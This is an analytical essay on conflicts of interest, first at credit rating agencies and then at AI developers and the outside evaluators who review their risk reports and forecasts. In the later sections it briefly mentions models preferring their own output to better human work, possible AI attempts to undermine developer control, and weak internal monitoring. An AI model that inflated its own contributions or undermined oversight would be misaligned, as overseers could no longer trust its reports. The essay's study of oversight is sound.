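Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers paid instead. They rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, where a generous rating was worth more to the agency or the issuer.

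The effect was small. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not that its new ratings were wrong. An agency considers a company's private information only if the company pays for the rating, so S&P may have learned reassuring facts it hadn't known. After the change, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Better information could explain some of the rise, though it doesn't obviously explain why ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greatest.

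Comparisons with agencies that investors pay are also mixed. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable, but slower to reflect a rising risk of default and worse at ranking companies by risk. By contrast, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Agencies with the same kind of payer performed differently, which suggests that skill and method matter too.

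Investors can also want a biased rating, because a fund loses money if a downgrade lowers the price of a bond it owns. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favored the positions their paying clients held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could check the rating.

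### Costly downgrades

More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have raised its interest bill by up to $225,000 a year. An honest agency should ignore that difference when it decides Disney's rating.

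Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26% from the average. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the client's interest rate and when the client was potentially more profitable for the agency.

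Shopping can't explain this, because the borrower had already chosen its agencies. The result also held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different points in the life of the same loan, which rules out many lasting differences between borrowers as the cause. It held even after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies.

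The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged a 6% higher margin over the benchmark rate when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, and they sold such loans more often and sooner. The extra yield was smaller in the market where funds bought the loans, so the less informed investors bore more of the cost. Agencies were about as reluctant to downgrade in 2016 as in 2001, and Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the government's settlements with S&P and Moody's had reduced that reluctance.

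### More competitors, worse ratings?

A new competitor can make an agency more likely to inflate its ratings, even if the same party still pays for them. In the earlier example, future business worth 12 was enough to keep the agency honest. If a rival is going to take a third of that business, the agency has only 8 left to lose, and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten company bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the yields investors demanded.

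S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation here as well. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't hide an unfavourable rating by refusing to pay for it.

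It is less certain that Fitch caused the decline, because the industries in which it grew may have differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and rejected them. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This dispute doesn't affect Griffin and colleagues' evidence that competition inflated CDO ratings, which compares two agencies' calculations for the same deal.

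### The case against blaming issuer-pays

Issuers paid for ratings of both company bonds and mortgage securities, so the payment model alone can't explain why only the mortgage ratings collapsed. An agency rating company bonds is more restrained because the borrower publishes audited accounts, other analysts can check the rating, and no small group of banks controls most of the business. Researchers have found inflation in company ratings too, but it is modest.

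Investors may also want high ratings if regulators use them. An insurer that can hold less capital against a bond because it is rated AAA benefits from the rating even if the insurer doubts its accuracy. Thomas McGuire of Moody's warned the SEC in 1995 that issuers were now buying "a license from a government" rather than credibility with investors. If investors want that license too, making them pay for ratings won't remove the pressure for high ones.

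Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, goes further and argues that S&P was simply bad at its job. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006 and almost none after 2007, so S&P had no new fees to win in that market by keeping its existing ratings high. It also had a damaged reputation to repair. Yet in April 2008, S&P gave investment-grade ratings to a third of the 292 bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to default, including 24 rated AAA. In July, UBS analysts expected 257 bonds to lose all their principal. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade, and all 257 lost everything.

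Lucas worked for UBS at the time, and for Moody's before and afterwards, but the outcome supports the UBS forecasts. The claim that S&P had nothing to gain is the weaker part of the argument. S&P still sold the same banks ratings for other kinds of debt, although Lucas doubts that they would have boycotted it over subprime downgrades. Lucas acknowledges that regulated investors also wanted to avoid downgrades of bonds they owned. At least some of S&P's staff were skilled, since its monitoring team had recognised the trouble in subprime bonds by January 2007.

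Lucas does not excuse the issuer-pays model. In Lucas's account, S&P lost its ability to analyze credit because it could make money for decades without being good at it. If that is right, changing who pays would remove the motive to inflate ratings but would not make them accurate.

### What the law changed

Lawmakers and regulators have tried to increase competition among rating agencies, make it harder for issuers to shop for favorable ratings, and reduce the official use of ratings. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

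The United States had begun to encourage competition among rating agencies before the crisis. A 2006 law made it easier for new agencies to gain official recognition, and by 2023 ten agencies had it. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 30,000 ratings in which the newer agencies tended to give higher grades than the three large ones to the same bonds. This is to be expected if a newcomer without a reputation has little besides high grades to offer an issuer.

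In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three large agencies to charge for their preliminary reviews of mortgage securities, whether or not the bank then hired them. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an upfront fee removes the agency's motive to inflate ratings. But the issuer can still hide a bad rating unless the law requires the agency to publish it, and an agency that gets paid regardless has less reason to do careful work. Lucas raises a simpler objection, that banks don't request reviews from agencies they know to be strict.

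The SEC also required issuers of structured securities to share their data with agencies they had not hired, so those agencies could publish ratings too. Lucas thinks the rule has probably produced no such ratings, because nobody pays for the work.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a larger change by removing credit ratings from federal financial regulation, so banks had less to gain from an inflated grade. State insurance regulators, who set their own rules, stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage securities but kept them for many other investments. Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which a public body would assign agencies to deals. The SEC reported in December 2012, and issuers still choose the agencies themselves. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) notes that the issuer-pays model has persisted despite the reforms.

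The EU began regulating credit rating agencies in 2009 and tightened its rules in 2013. An issuer that wants a rating for a structured security must now hire at least two agencies. Agencies must disclose which deals they have reviewed, even when the issuer then chose another agency, and this directly addresses ratings shopping. Investors can sue agencies that break the rules intentionally or through gross negligence. The two-agency rule is less promising than disclosure because the issuer still selects both agencies, and 85% of the AAA debt in Griffin and colleagues' CDO sample already had ratings from both Moody's and S&P.

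Lucas would let issuers keep paying for ratings but cap an agency's income from those fees at what it earns by selling research to investors. Agencies now earn about 20 times as much from rating fees as from such research, so they would have to earn far more from research or give up most of their rating fees.

### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that investment funds and other non-bank lenders make directly to companies. Insurers buy many of these loans and often rely on ratings that rating agencies show only to the borrower and the investors.

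These ratings combine several conditions that favour inflated grades. The borrower or the fund arranging the loan can choose the agency. An insurer may want a high grade because it reduces the capital it must hold. Few outsiders can see the rating or the borrower's accounts, which lowers the chance of exposure. If the fee is 1 and the chance of exposure is 2%, inflating a rating is profitable on average unless exposure would lose the agency at least 50 in future business.

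That is a reason to expect inflated ratings, but it doesn't measure the inflation. Herpfer and Maturana's results show that agencies still favour paying clients when they rate companies that borrow through loans, but those companies have public ratings that anyone can check. Private lenders also have their own money at risk and may know the borrower better than any agency does, so they may depend less on the rating. Insurance regulators are in the best position to find out whether private ratings are inflated, because they can see the ratings and have the same loans assessed by someone the borrower doesn't pay.

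## Do AI developers' claims about their own systems show the same bias?

The evidence so far suggests that AI developers' claims show the same bias only partly. In 2025 and 2026, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about how soon their systems would improve, while most outsiders were too pessimistic by a wider margin. Developers' claims about existing systems deserve more suspicion, because developers choose which measurements to publish and sometimes use their own models to make them.

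### What a developer gains from each claim

A bank's analyst usually gains by praising a client, whereas an AI developer may gain by reporting a high or low number, depending on the claim.

| Claim | What a high figure brings | What a low figure brings | Expected lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of future capability | Capital and staff | Less attention from regulators | High |
| Capability of a current model | Customers | Avoids a threshold that calls for more safeguards | High, except near a threshold |
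| Risk from a current model | Attention, or influence over regulation | Permission to release the model | Low |
| Risk from future AI | Attention, or influence over regulation | Reassured customers and investors | Unclear |

Anthropic has made all of these claims. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching a Nobel prize winner's in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called Anthropic the only AI company with an official date and doubted the forecast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic later announced in a paper that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, and in the same paper called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development.

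Anthropic's incentives don't clearly favour either alarm or reassurance. That warning could help sell its systems by suggesting they are powerful, but a pause would also cost the company revenue. Averaging all these claims could show no bias even if the company had shaded every one, some towards alarm and others towards reassurance, just as averaging early and late earnings forecasts can hide a walk-down.

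### How company leaders' forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. AI experts underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it even more. The table shows some of the outsiders' forecasting errors.

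| What they forecast | Outside forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
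| AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and counted four as misses. Company leaders made three of those four, including the March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

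The two scorings differ partly in how they treat lateness. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. In September 2026, 18 months after Amodei's prediction, Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Infobae's account of a company securities filing. That timing is at the very end of Todd's range, and the figure is probably unusually high at Anthropic. The Ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average.

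### Would a discount have helped?

Someone who had read the research on stock analysts might have adjusted every company leader's forecast for optimism. Even a mild adjustment would have helped. For example, doubling the time the leaders predicted would have turned "six months" into a year, the middle of Todd's range.

Ignoring the leaders and trusting outsiders would have made the forecasts much worse. A comment on Todd's earlier essay *The case for AGI by 2030* recommended a similar approach, treating company leaders' statements as "a weak data point". It cited a survey in which the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) by 2081.

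The discount works less well here because AI developers know things that outsiders don't. Michaely and Womack found no sign that underwriters' analysts had better information than their rivals, but an AI developer can use its models for months before anyone else sees them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's estimate in the autumn was at least 1.5. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then examined the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Discounting Anthropic's figure would have moved it further from METR's.

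### Eighteen months is one draw

Suppose that fast and slow periods of AI progress are equally likely, and that a benchmark score rises by 40 points in a fast period and 10 in a slow one. An honest forecaster would predict the average, 25 points. After a fast period, a developer who always predicts 45 will look only 5 points too optimistic, while the honest forecaster will look 15 points too pessimistic. Over many periods, the honest forecaster's errors will average zero, while the developer's forecasts will average 20 points too high.

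Todd's comparison covers only one period of rapid progress, so it can't distinguish a well-informed leader from one who always predicts rapid progress. Scoring more forecasts from the same months adds less evidence than their number suggests, because the same few models produced most of the results. By contrast, most of stock analysts' average error comes from a few bad years.

Outsiders underestimated progress on some benchmarks but not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

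Even the judgment of a single forecast can change within a year. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by December the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Within weeks a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. But METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

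### When the developer's model does the rating

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is meant to show the public to what extent AI is building its successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that it did none of this work fully autonomously.

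Anthropic's method, as described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), leaves much of the judgement to Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude model assigned a level on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised. Work counts as led by AI if the model does most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

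There is some reason to distrust a model's rating of its own part in a project. Epoch AI (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that overrates its own work might also overrate its part in a project, though Epoch AI did not test that.

Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. If the rater mistook one in ten collaborative tasks for tasks that Claude led, the true share of Claude-led tasks would be about 19% instead of 26%, though most of the rise since February would still be real. An error that grew as the models became more fluent would be harder to spot. People who don't work for Anthropic could check for one by rating a random sample of the same tasks.

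Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it does not measure the speed of progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that delegating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither necessarily speeds up research. People may become the bottleneck because they still do the work that nobody can specify as a task.

### What outsiders measured

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. This supports the developers' general claim that their models are improving very quickly.

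The models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six recent models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

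These results are consistent with the 26%, because a model can lead a well-specified task while a person decides which tasks are worth doing. They also show how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but they scored 65% and 82% on Epoch's real work. A developer whose model does better on benchmarks than in practice has an incentive to publish its benchmark scores.

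### A number Anthropic had reason to keep low

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. A higher estimate of this speedup makes Claude sound more impressive but also brings the company closer to the threshold.

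In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

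In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but including other developers' models reduced this to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

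Anthropic's public wording accurately summarized its central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and it leaned in the direction one would expect given the threshold. If the company was trying to hide the acceleration, it did not do so for long. In September Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and in early November Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

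The threshold may also have influenced an earlier calculation. Anthropic's staff had estimated that a new model made them about four times as productive. The company said doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the staff's estimate, but also argued that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough to double progress. By October, staff polls put the gain at about twelvefold, while METR estimated that overall progress had about doubled. METR regards the polls as very loose evidence, but taken at face value they suggest that Anthropic's 40-fold figure was much too high.

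### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can mislead with accurate scores if it publishes only the best ones. Chatbot Arena is a popular ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

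Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points above that version's true level, on average. An issuer who picks the most favourable of three honest credit ratings benefits from the same effect, but a developer with 27 versions has many more scores to choose from.

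The ranking's operators disputed the study, replying that every developer was welcome to submit more models and that one developer's decision to test more than another did not make the ranking unfair. Testing also has a legitimate use, since versions differ and a developer needs to find the one people like. New votes on the released model would gradually remove the part of its lead that came from luck. But readers can't correct the early score unless they know how many versions the developer tried, just as investors can't correct a consensus without knowing which analysts stayed silent.

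Developers also choose what to measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, a figure that measures the amount of code but not its value. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

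Stock analysts show the least bias in the outputs that are easiest to check. Benchmark scores are also easy to check, but AI developers have more control over them. A developer can train its model for a test or report a different test, while an analyst can't choose the single profit figure that a forecast is checked against.

### Sincere belief or deliberate shading

People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI developer, so its staff will tend to make optimistic forecasts even if nobody asks them to. Similarly, an honest bank can win a company's business because its analyst is enthusiastic about the company.

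Users can also be sincerely wrong about how much AI helps them. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* describes a trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the trial shows why staff surveys are weak evidence. If the error stayed constant, though, surveys could still measure how much AI's benefit had grown. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* makes that argument about Anthropic's surveys, in which the estimated gain in coding productivity rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months.

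Developers who are sincerely optimistic should make the same forecasts in private as in public, and should lean the same way whatever the company stands to gain. If they are deliberately shading their forecasts, their public figures should differ from their private ones in whichever direction helps the company. The two versions of Anthropic's August document are the closest thing to such a test so far. They show a small gap in the direction that favors the company, but a single case can't establish a pattern, and companies also simplify for the public without meaning to mislead.

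Better evidence would come from comparing dated internal forecasts with what the company said publicly in the same month. Anthropic has shown METR some of its predictions for a future model, so at least some internal forecasts exist. A complete list of the tests a developer ran, including unpublished ones, would show how selectively it reported them. Researchers could also compare employees' forecasts from before they joined, while they worked there and after they left. If people were just as optimistic before they joined, hiring would explain much of the bias.

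### What a stock-market listing might reveal

A stock market listing adds another test of whether executives believe their claims, because a company faces stricter liability for its prospectus than for what its executives say elsewhere. If Anthropic's filings were consistently more cautious than its blog posts and interviews from the same weeks, its executives would probably not fully believe the bolder claims.

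Lawyers complicate the comparison because they may cut claims that executives sincerely believe, and they add warnings about even remote dangers because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue. "May imminently meet" could therefore be a frank admission or a legal precaution. Figures for the share of code written by AI, or the speed of a company's progress, are more useful than warnings because outsiders can later check them.

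Researchers could also track whether a developer's public claims change when it lists on a stock exchange, compared with those of developers that did not list at the same time. When brokers went public, their analysts became slightly less optimistic, perhaps only temporarily. A similar change at Anthropic would suggest that some of its earlier optimism was deliberate, because fear of lawsuits can change what people publish much faster than what they believe.

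## Can outside evaluators of AI developers avoid the rating agencies' problems?

Outside evaluators can avoid some of the rating agencies' problems. Several take no payment from the developers they assess, and no law rewards a developer for earning a particular grade. But developers choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators may see, and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports. An evaluator that offends a developer may also lose access to the developer's models. Fear of losing access could make evaluators' reports more lenient, much as fear of losing fees inflated credit ratings.

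### How a developer's risk report gets reviewed

A developer first tests its own models. At Anthropic, staff then write a risk report in which they argue that the chance of a catastrophe is low. They produce a private version and a redacted public one. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reads the private version, asks for other internal data and publishes a review of the argument. Anthropic can ask for redactions before the review comes out.

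METR sometimes finds mistakes that Anthropic then corrects. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it published one review of the text it first received and another of the revision it expected from Anthropic, and it recommended that people read the first review. Before 2008, by contrast, a bank could adjust a deal until it passed, and bond investors saw only the final rating.

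OpenAI has used outside tests mainly to supplement those it runs under its own safety policy. For example, OpenAI says outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception and for skill at cyberattacks.

The table compares these arrangements with the rating of mortgage securities.

| Question | Rating agency before 2008 | Outside evaluator in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The issuer or its bank | The developer |
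| Who pays? | The issuer | Often donors, sometimes the developer |
| Who grants access? | The bank, which supplied data on the loans | The developer |
| Who controls publication? | The issuer could keep an unwanted rating secret | The evaluator, apart from the developer's redactions |
| What does a good result bring? | More buyers, who needed less capital to hold the bond | Public trust, but no automatic legal benefit |

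### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff.

Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

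Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because their authority comes from the law.

Redaction is also more limited than it was for METR's largest published study of Anthropic, which estimated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The study began in August and came out on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

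Readers of that study had to trust METR's judgement, much as bond investors had to trust a rating committee. The readers were better off in one way, because METR told them that important evidence was missing. Moody's did not tell the general market that it had loosened its standard for Aaa ratings.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

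Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

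Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. If the most worrying behaviour appears in that model, the public won't learn about it from Transluce's report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a rule quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). This would apply, for example,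 if an engineer told Apollo that a safeguard was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for weaknesses that attackers could use, but for other findings it mostly helps the company, which can announce the problem and its solution together.

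### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic did not pay METR for the study of research speed, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. METR also uses tokens from developers for its own research and engineering, so they are a modest non-cash benefit. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

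Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to the developers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one evaluation fee, but it has a business group that helps companies adopt Claude, and that business could suffer if Accenture's evaluators criticised Anthropic harshly.

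Accountants have had this problem before. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Enron then collapsed in a fraud that Arthur Andersen had not exposed.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. A possible buyer can influence an assessor without paying it, as happened when stock analysts shaded their forecasts for banks that might hire them.

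### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator that takes no money still needs access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on it to avoid damaging findings. If it cared only about its own interests, it would soften a report when

chance that criticism costs it access × value of access > chance of exposure × value of reputation lost

Suppose an evaluator values its access to a developer and its reputation at 100 each. If a blunt report adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing access, the expected loss from being blunt is 5. If outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering that the evaluator softened its report, and discovery would destroy its reputation, the expected loss from softening is 2. The evaluator does better by softening, even though nobody has paid it. If the chance of discovery were 10%, it would do better by being blunt.

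Publicity makes it harder for a developer to punish criticism, because one that cut off METR after a critical review would look as if it had something to hide. But redactions make it harder for readers to tell when a report is too lenient.

The small number of developers adds to the pressure on evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator working with only these four companies would lose a quarter of its subjects if one withdrew.

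Personal ties could also matter. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But the field is small, and a strict rule against such ties could exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

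### METR's reviews as a test of independence

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between May and November 2026. The first concerned the risk that the company's models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it.

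METR's October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

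The last of the three, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR thus accepted Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, which is weak evidence about its independence. If an honest reviewer would agree with nine out of ten such conclusions, it would agree with three in a row 73% of the time, compared with 100% for a reviewer that always sided with the developer.

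METR's criticisms are better evidence, because an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have reported that secret examples made the company's monitoring look worse. S&P's monitoring team also found problems in mortgage securities, but the public heard about only some of them.

METR agreed in October mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, and METR will then either need better evidence of safety or have to disagree with a developer that wants to release a model.

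### No defaults to count

Investors eventually learned how bad the mortgage ratings were because thousands of securities failed. Nobody can score an evaluator's opinion about catastrophic risk that way. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. There is still about a 90% chance that nothing happens in ten years, and the evaluator would then appear to have been right. This is the most harmful difference from credit ratings, because it removes the usual way to expose a lenient assessor.

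Methods for evaluating AI are also less settled than methods for rating credit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. A good score on a safety benchmark may show only that the model learned during training to do well on that benchmark.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. A single logged attempt could refute that claim, whereas no single event short of a catastrophe could refute "the risk is low". Evaluators could also forecast how many smaller incidents a developer will have in the next six months. That would quickly give them a track record, though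 skill at predicting small incidents may not carry over to large ones.

### Other ways to pay for an audit

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay, or business customers in sensitive industries could. A regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one option because there is little evidence about which works best. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could benefit from wider auditing, and two work for an insurance start-up.

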